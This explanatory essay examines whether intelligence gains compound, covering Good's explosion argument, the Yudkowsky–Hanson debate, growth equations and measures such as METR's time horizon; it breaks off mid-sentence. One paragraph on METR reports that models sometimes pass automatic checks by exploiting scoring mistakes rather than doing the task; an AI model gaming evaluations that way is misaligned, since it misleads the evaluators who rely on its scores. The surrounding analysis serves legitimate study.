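# Does intelligence compound? Gains in technology, system-building and learning speed, and how they are measured

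## What does it mean to say that gains from intelligence compound?

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and acquire new skills. People use it to make things, and some of those things, such as lathes, laboratories and schools, help them solve further problems. Intelligence compounds if this help is large enough that each improvement makes the next come faster. A modest rise in ability can then grow into a very large one. If each improvement does little for the next, progress needs a constant supply of extra people, money or time from outside.

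Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, but each half of the definition above has defenders. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) stresses problem-solving, defining intelligence as the power to reach outcomes one ranks highly, across many kinds of problem and with little computation. The AI researcher François Chollet stresses learning, and would measure how much capability a system gains for a given amount of data, prior knowledge and computing power.

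Gains can carry over to later problems through tools, larger systems and learning. Tools are the most familiar of these. A carpenter who builds a flat, heavy workbench cuts straighter joints on it, and can then build a better bench. Larger systems can help by dividing the work. Three cooks who split the grill, the sauces and the plating between them serve more dinners than if each cooked whole meals alone, as long as the parts of each dish are ready together, and they can use the hours saved to work out a better routine. Learning one thing can also make the next easier to learn. Someone who speaks Spanish picks up Italian sooner than someone who speaks only English, and will find Portuguese easier still after learning both.

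An improvement, however large, compounds only if it raises the rate at which further improvements are made. Suppose a workshop makes 100 chairs a year. If a new saw lifts output to 120, where it stays, the gain is one-off. If the foreman instead finds savings each year that add ten chairs to annual output, output grows steadily (110, 120, 130) and reaches 350 after 25 years. If each improvement also helps the staff find the next, and output rises by 10 per cent a year (110, 121, 133), the gains compound and output reaches about 1,080 after 25 years. Steady and compounding growth look almost the same for the first two years, which is one reason people argue about which kind they are seeing.

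### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists use for growth of this sort:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of a technology or an AI system, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the general pace. Most of the disagreement is about the exponent r, which determines how strongly capability feeds back into the speed of improvement. At r = 0 there is no feedback and A rises in a straight line, like the steady workshop, while any r above 0 gives some compounding.

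The exponent r is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input when the others are held fixed. Here the input is capability and the output is the speed of improvement. If r is 0.5, one per cent more capability raises the speed by about half a per cent, and doubling capability raises it by 41 per cent. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed. If r is 1.5, doubling capability multiplies the speed by 2.8.

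The table shows how much the exponent affects the number of years each doubling takes. A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so capability at first grows by 10 per cent a year whatever the exponent.

| Exponent | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 60.0 |
| r = 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 27.7 |
| r = 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 15.0 |

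With r = 0.5, capability (A) rises by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth rate falls to 5 per cent a year when A reaches 4 and to 2.5 per cent when A reaches 16, so each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1, growth is exponential, at a constant 10 per cent a year. With r = 1.5, the growth rate rises to 20 per cent a year at A = 4 and 40 per cent at A = 16. After 19 years, A is 3.8, 6.7 and 400 in the three cases respectively, and with r = 1.5 it reaches infinity in year 20.

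So "compounding" covers three different futures, and the dramatic claims about intelligence concern only the one in which r is above 1. In that future, the growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input, such as people, money or computing power, grows. A rising curve alone does not establish that growth is self-sustaining in this way. Ord describes a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones in which technology grows exponentially only because the population does too. If the number of researchers were fixed, the percentage growth rate would fall.

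Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He expects something to stop the process earlier, either a ceiling on capability or a limit on how quickly each round of improvement can finish. He puts most weight on the time per round, which he calls the generation time, because someone has to build a new chip or train a new model before anyone can use it to develop the next one. If every round adds a fixed percentage and no round can take less than, say, a month, growth settles into an ordinary exponential, possibly a very fast one. If the gain per round keeps increasing, growth can still outpace every exponential, but with a fixed generation time it cannot reach infinity by any set date.

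Ord also warns against reading too much into a measured elasticity. A value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is some evidence against one, but the outcome depends on the whole curve, and a measurement covers only part of it. The value also depends on the scale used, since a quantity that grows exponentially on one scale grows linearly on the logarithm of that scale.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

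The idea that machines might drive such a process goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this could happen. He supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen.

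The most widely cited version of the argument is from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good's argument has the following steps.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person, and can design a machine better than the one people designed, namely itself.
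4. That successor is a better designer again, and can design something better still.
5. So machine intelligence explodes, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The first premise is open to dispute, but the argument is weakest in the inference from the fourth step to the fifth. Even if every machine can design a better one, the total gain can be limited. If the first successor is 10 per cent better than its designer, the next 5 per cent better than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever but level off at about 21 per cent above the starting point. Progress can also slow because design takes longer. If each generation takes twice as long to design as the one before, progress soon becomes imperceptible even with a constant 10 per cent gain per generation.

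The argument depends on a further premise, that each improvement makes systems capable enough to achieve the next, harder one. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls this the proportionality thesis: among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not argue for this premise.

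Jones's model shows what "paying for the next one" would require. In that model the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the technology they already have, A:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. β is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find. With L fixed, the exponent on A is below 1 and percentage growth slows. If AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently they use computing power, every gain in A adds to the research force, because the same computers can run more AI researchers. L then equals computing power multiplied by A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away.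 For illustration, if λ is 0.5, a β of 0.3 gives r = 1.2 and percentage growth speeds up, while a β of 0.8 gives r = 0.7 and it slows. Ord notes that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since real systems could improve in both ways.

Good himself had considered how this might fail in his 1962 essay. Machines might reach a ceiling and be only "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, or a brain above a certain size might be too hard to organise, as firms and countries can be. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

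### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, calls the missing premise "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which makes it sound measurable. He asks how much new ability a mind gains when it uses its existing ability to become bigger, faster or better designed, and whether that gain is enough to support the next round of improvement.

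Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, as a simple starting case that he says proves nothing about minds. A reactor's output depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If that number is below one, the reaction dies away. In the Chicago pile it was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because a small share of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per round was the same in both cases, and only the length of the round differed. Ord later singled out that length as a neglected quantity.

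Yudkowsky then sketches three possibilities for minds. In an "intelligence fizzle" the return is below one. The work needed to solve most search problems grows exponentially with their size, so performance might rise only with the logarithm of the effort. Suppose a machine spends 1,000 units of work improving itself and gains the natural logarithm of that, 6.908 units. If it adds those to the original thousand and tries again, it gains 6.915, so reinvestment has achieved almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion" the return is slightly above one, as it seems to have been in the world economy for many decades, and AI raises the growth rate gradually as it takes over more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion" the return is well above one and the rounds are short, because a program can rewrite its own code or buy more computing time without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

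Yudkowsky's case for the explosion begins with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in cognition did not require exponentially more selection. This is thin support, because Yudkowsky himself calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and natural selection is a very different process from a designer improving its own design.

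### Engelbart's plan and Hanson's objection

While Good was speculating about machines that improve machines, Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed something similar for people. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) argued that native intelligence was probably not what limited people's effectiveness, which also depends on four things that can be redesigned: artifacts (physical tools), language, methods of work, and training. He wanted to treat these four and the trained person as one system, and expected any one improvement to lead to a chain of others. His proposal includes all three channels discussed here: technology, system-building, and learning speed.

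Engelbart planned to make the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the slower ones. He therefore chose to equip computer programmers first. Their work is easy to test, since a program either runs or does not, and the research itself was largely programming. A team of four to six people would build tools for the same kind of programming that building the tools required. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. He thought the results would be obvious without careful measurement, and advised bringing in more science if no gains appeared after about a year.

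In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the group dispersed.

The economist Robin Hanson took this as a test case when he debated Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, an exchange later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson describes cycles in which one tool helps improve a second, which helps improve a third, which helps improve the first. He thinks such cycles contribute to all growth, and that when they are short and strong, a set of tools may improve very quickly for a while. But these bursts usually run out, and by his count no more than three in human history have caused a large and lasting change in the growth rate of the world economy.

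Hanson asks the reader to imagine a company, UberTool, that keeps its tools to itself, uses them to improve one another, and emerges able to dominate most industries. Engelbart came closest to this, with early insight into the most powerful invention of his century, a skilled team and a deliberate plan of self-improvement. Yet his tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have changed much for them, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users. On this view, growth comes from many small innovations spread across an economy, and a small group that isolates itself loses access to most of them. Information also leaks, which Hanson thinks is the main reason farming and industry left a much smaller gap between winners and losers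 than the origin of life did, when one form eliminated all trace of any other.

Yudkowsky's short answer in the debate was "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further production. He thought that this, together with the advantage that builds up from earlier wins, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. His 2013 report gives a longer answer, that every past round of growth left the human brain unchanged. Farming, science and computers all brought gains, but nobody could use them to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself. In his illustration, human engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months, and then the engineers themselves start running on the chips. The next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months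 however many doublings follow. Yudkowsky does not believe these figures, but he does think faster engineers should mean faster progress in chips, unless chips happen to become harder to design at exactly the moment when AI takes over the work.

Hanson wrote in the debate that he did not see why AI systems should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He accepts that growth could be fast, and in a 1998 paper he calculated that an economy in which computers can do the work of skilled people might double in months. But he rejects the idea that the growth would happen inside one project and leave everyone else behind.

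Engelbart's history is weaker evidence than Hanson treats it as, because it is a single case and the money ran out. The tools also improved only part of the team's work. A better text editor speeds up writing a program but helps much less with deciding which program to write. That fits Yudkowsky's account, in which the feedback loop was weak because it left out the thinking. The history also fits Hanson's account, since the mouse and hypertext later raised productivity, after many other people had worked on them.

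The past growth curves that Yudkowsky lists do not favour one side either. Exponentially more computing power raises a chess program's rating only linearly. Better algorithms did far more. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with roughly a fifth of the computing speed. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but the world may have changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law of returns covers all these cases, and that picking the case most like AI is a poor way to forecast. He would rather model each case from its causes, for example by treating progress in chess programs as a function of computing power and the hours engineers have spent on the algorithms.

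## How can gains from intelligence be measured?

The growth equation requires a number for capability, A. Computer chips have speeds and chess programs have ratings, but intelligence has no agreed unit, and the shape of the growth curve can depend on which unit a researcher picks. IQ, the best-known score, does not provide one because it only ranks people.

### Why IQ has no natural unit

To build an IQ scale, test designers give the same questions to a large sample of people, rank the results and fit them to a bell curve. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. Someone who scores 115 has done better than about 84 per cent of the sample, and someone who scores 130 better than about 98 per cent. The ranking is informative because people who do well on one kind of test, such as word problems, tend to do well on very different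 kinds, such as spatial puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the common factor g, for general intelligence.

If the designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, two people with IQs of 70 and 140 would score 300 and 767. The ratio between their scores would rise from 2 to about 2.6, although neither person had changed. So "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on an IQ scale, and neither does "10 per cent more intelligent each year". A ranking also cannot show a gain that everyone shares. If the whole population became better at solving problems, the average would return to 100 once the designers standardised the test on a new sample.

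Most IQ tests do little to measure learning directly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that they consist of one-off problems, so a quick learner with little schooling can score badly. A "dynamic" test would give feedback after each problem and track how fast the person adapts. Psychologists have tried such tests, but they take much more of the tester's time and leave more room for the tester's bias.

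### Reward across many environments

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They compared psychologists' definitions and found a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they describe an agent that acts and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In their simplest example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player eventually notices if they are biased and changes the guess.

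An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward, added up over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which cannot exceed 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

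The weights are needed because an infinite number of environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test.

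The formula ranks some simple programs in a sensible order. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because almost every environment has some pattern it can use. A program that remembers two steps does better, and one that also plans a step ahead does better still. The highest score goes to AIXI, an idealised agent that would always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

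Nobody can calculate the score, however, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, which practical tests can only approximate. Legg and Veness tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for any reasonable language, but a 10-bit difference in the length of an environment's description changes the environment's weight a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The objection matters because the environments people care about, such as a hospital or a stock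 market, may not have short descriptions.

Universal intelligence scores also can't exceed 1, because the weights add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment. An agent that scores 0.6 can therefore never double its score, and even an intelligence explosion would appear on this scale as a curve that flattens out.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any task even if it cannot cope with anything new. He therefore separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is a learning system, and a chess network it trains is a skill program. Only the algorithm can be intelligent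 in his sense, however well the network plays.

In outline, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The value of a task is how much the tester cares about it. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains when training starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives during training, counting only what is new to it, so repeated material does not lower a fast learner's score. The full version also averages over the different courses of training that could lead to the skill, which lowers the score of a learner that only sometimes succeeds.

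Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that the system's starting knowledge and the simplest answer to the training examples don't explain. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. Suppose the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point, at −0.1, is true. A program that stores every past point and copies the label of the nearest one labels this point correctly. It is longer than the simple rule, but the extra length prepares it for new cases.

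Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs 0.4 units of experience, its ratio is 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. If the second needs 1.0, its ratio is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent on that task. "Twice as intelligent" therefore has a meaning, but only for a chosen set of tasks and a chosen value for each. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. He leaves out computing time, energy and risk, which he says other versions could include.

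The formula puts prior knowledge in the denominator, such as the Spanish a person already knows when they start learning Italian. Knowing more therefore doesn't raise the score unless the learner also turns knowledge into new skill more efficiently. This is useful for isolating gains in learning, but it excludes much of what makes one discovery help with the next. In the basic version, the learner even starts every task with its memory wiped, although Chollet says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning.

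In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich raises a more technical objection, showing that a task's generalisation difficulty can move from one end of the scale to the other depending on the programming language. If the two program lengths in the ratio are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty is almost 1. No algorithm can calculate these lengths in general, or even estimate them to within a fixed error. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency, but thinks the mathematics is more an inspiration for the idea than support for it.

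Chollet turned the idea into a set of visual puzzles, ARC, which require only knowledge people have from early childhood, such as how objects behave and how to count small numbers. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), researchers who use such a test risk measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle and calling it general intelligence.

### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, leaves out how an agent learns and looks only at the result. The method is to rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, find the share that are at least as good as the one it reached, and take a logarithm:

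bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a gardener can lay out some flower beds in 1,024 ways and picks a layout that only seven others equal or beat. A random choice would do at least as well about once in 128 attempts, so the gardener's choice scores 7 bits. The single best layout would score 10 bits.

The same calculation could apply to a person, a chess program or natural selection, because it doesn't require knowing how any of them works. It does require a list of possible outcomes and an estimate of how likely each would be without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls these probabilities the default distribution. Adding 3,072 terrible layouts to the gardener's list would raise the score for the same flower beds to 9 bits.

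Counting bits also requires knowing what the agent wants. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has about a one in a billion chance of occurring, and anyone could claim afterwards that some mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that supposing a goal is worthwhile only if it helps to predict what happens next. He also grants that nobody will be able to calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems.

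Commenters on the essay noted that the formula doesn't measure effort, so an agent that needs a billion attempts gets the same score as one that succeeds at the first. One pointed out that finding the highest of many hills looks harder than climbing the only hill in a landscape, but can score the same number of bits. Another asked how optimisation differs from wealth, since money also helps people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that bits measure the size of the target, and that judging how impressive a search is requires a more complicated measure. His own definition of intelligence also requires breadth and efficiency, so measuring it again raises the problem of how to choose domains and count resources.

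Bits are a logarithmic measure. When an agent goes from 10 bits to 20, its score doubles, but the targets it can hit shrink from about one outcome in a thousand to about one in a million. If it gains one bit a year, its score grows linearly while the size of the target it can hit shrinks exponentially, halving each year.

### The time horizon

One of the best-known scores for AI models is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

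METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets the number. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. If h is 214 minutes and b is 1, the model has a 67 per cent chance of completing a 107-minute task and a 33 per cent chance for a 428-minute task.

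These percentages are averages, and performance varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

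The horizon has grown quickly. METR (2026) updated the measurements and enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024, so growth on this scale has been at least exponential and seems to have sped up. The older set of tasks gave doubling times of 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024, so the size of the speed-up depends partly on the tasks.

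METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the others. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

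Cheating makes the top of the scale even harder to read. A model can sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in how the task is scored. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Their decisions can substantially change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and a quarter of those passes involve cheating. Its horizon appears to be above 16 hours if those passes count as successes, but below 16 hours if they count as failures, because the success rate drops to 45 per cent.

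The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. That makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but the analysis could not test whether it did.

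METR addressed some of these limits in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

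Work inside AI companies may show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's figures could still be right for its own tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. But fast progress on tasks a computer can mark is weak evidence of equally fast progress in research.

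### The same progress on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of test by combining results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and a model's expected result depends on the distance between the two. Researchers can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The index cannot measure abilities that no benchmark covers. Its zero point and the size of one point are conventions, as they are for IQ, so a model with a score of 150 is not 20 per cent more capable than one with 125.

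In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24.2 points, or 19 per cent. The time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a factor of 61. That is just under six doublings, or about four ECI points per doubling. If this ratio held throughout, linear growth in the ECI would correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. At 15 ECI points a year, the horizon would double about every 99 days, close to METR's figure of 89 days for models since 2024.

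The exchange rate is approximate. It is based on two models, which are too few to show whether the relation between them is linear. On METR's older tasks, the same two models had horizons of 5.4 and 138 minutes, which gives about five points per doubling. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made some recent horizons up to a fifth too long. If GPT-5's horizon were a fifth shorter, the rate would still be about four points per doubling.

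METR's chart shows an exponential and Epoch's shows a straight line for the same models, so the shape of either curve is not by itself evidence of whether gains compound.

A tenfold rise in the time horizon can reflect a larger or smaller improvement, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for a model changes with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes fell in the range where difficulty hardly changes, so the chart probably overstates how much the models improved over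 that period.

### Which claims survive a change of scale?

Ord warned that an elasticity depends on the scale, and the growth equation shows how far. Suppose capability on one scale follows dA/dt = kA^r, and a second researcher uses B = A^p, where p is above 0. The chain rule of calculus gives:

dB/dt = pA^(p−1) × kA^r = pkA^(r+p−1)

Replacing A with B^(1/p) gives:

dB/dt = pkB^(1 + (r−1)/p)

The new exponent is 1 + (r − 1)/p, which is above 1 when r is above 1, equal to 1 when r is 1, and below 1 when r is below 1. The table shows two such changes of scale and a logarithm, which does not give a constant exponent.

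| Exponent for A | Exponent for A² | Exponent for √A | Curve of log A |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | slows down |
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 | straight line |
| r = 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 | speeds up |

Two researchers whose scales are powers of each other can disagree about the size of r, but they will agree on whether it is above or below 1. They may still disagree about whether there is any feedback. If r = 0.5 when progress is measured by A, each gain in A helps a little with the next, but √A rises at a constant rate, as if there were no feedback.

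Taking a logarithm changes the shape of growth more. If dA/dt = kA^r and B = log A, then dB/dt = kA^(r−1). When r is 1, this rate is constant, so exponential growth in A becomes linear growth in B. The time horizon and the ECI are related in roughly this way, with the ECI rising linearly as the time horizon grows exponentially. When r is above 1, B still accelerates.

Conversely, replacing B with an exponential of B can create an acceleration. Linear growth becomes exponential, and growth with r = 0.5 becomes growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. The r = 0.5 case would then meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, even though B's own percentage growth rate falls.

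Changing the scale is less able to create or remove growth that reaches infinity by a set date. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, A was 400 after 19 years and infinite in year 20. Its square root after 19 years is only 20 and its natural logarithm only 6, but both still become infinite in year 20. Only a scale with a ceiling, such as universal intelligence, can hide this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind. But hardly anyone expects capability to become infinite, so the claims people argue about still depend on the scale, unless they concern something with its own unit.

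### Measuring effects on output

Economists therefore prefer to measure what an improvement does to output. A factory's output has a unit, and so does the computing power needed to train an AI model. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

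In their basic model, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find further improvements in the algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of two effects:

(change in capability per 1% gain in efficiency) × (% change in the speed of algorithmic improvement per unit of capability)

Multiplying the effect of efficiency on capability by the effect of capability on research cancels the unit of capability. If Epoch made each ECI point half as large, a given gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would have half the effect on research, so the product would be the same. Replacing the ECI with the time horizon would also leave the product unchanged, because the chain rule applies to any smooth change of scale.

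They tentatively calculate, for example, that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra ECI point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate, based on reports by AI engineers, is that the actual effect has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. If four ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, each doubling would have to raise productivity by at least 77 per cent, but the estimated gain is about 42 per cent. Although the percentages differ, the effect falls short on both scales, and by the same proportion when the gains are compared as logarithms.

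This method also separates improvements in AI research from improvements in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues give economic output its own equation because AI systems might become much better at the narrow tasks that speed up their own development but improve little at other work, a difference that a single capability score might not show.

Output is also hard to measure, since it depends on money, equipment and other people as well as on intelligence. METR's November 2026 study of the AI company Anthropic shows how much estimates can differ. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According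 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR also warned that the 1.9 might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

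## Did sharper minds or larger communities produce better tools?

Even in the Stone Age, output depended on other people as well as on intelligence. A toolmaker might have outdone her ancestors because she had a better brain, or because she had learned from many people who had each improved the craft a little. Stone tools are useful for telling these explanations apart because they survive from the past 3.3 million years, during which the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size.

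Anthropologists call the second process cumulative culture. People keep a useful change, pass it on by teaching or imitation, and add to it, until the result is more complicated than anything one person could invent in a lifetime.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) counts the steps in making stone tools to find out when human ancestors began to depend on cumulative culture. The counts rely on published descriptions by archaeologists, who can often work out how someone made a tool from the scars on it and the waste flakes lying nearby. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) lists 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone so that it flakes better or turning the core, the block from which the flakes come. Each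 step counts once, however often the toolmaker repeats it, so the total shows how many techniques the toolmaker combined but not how long the work took.

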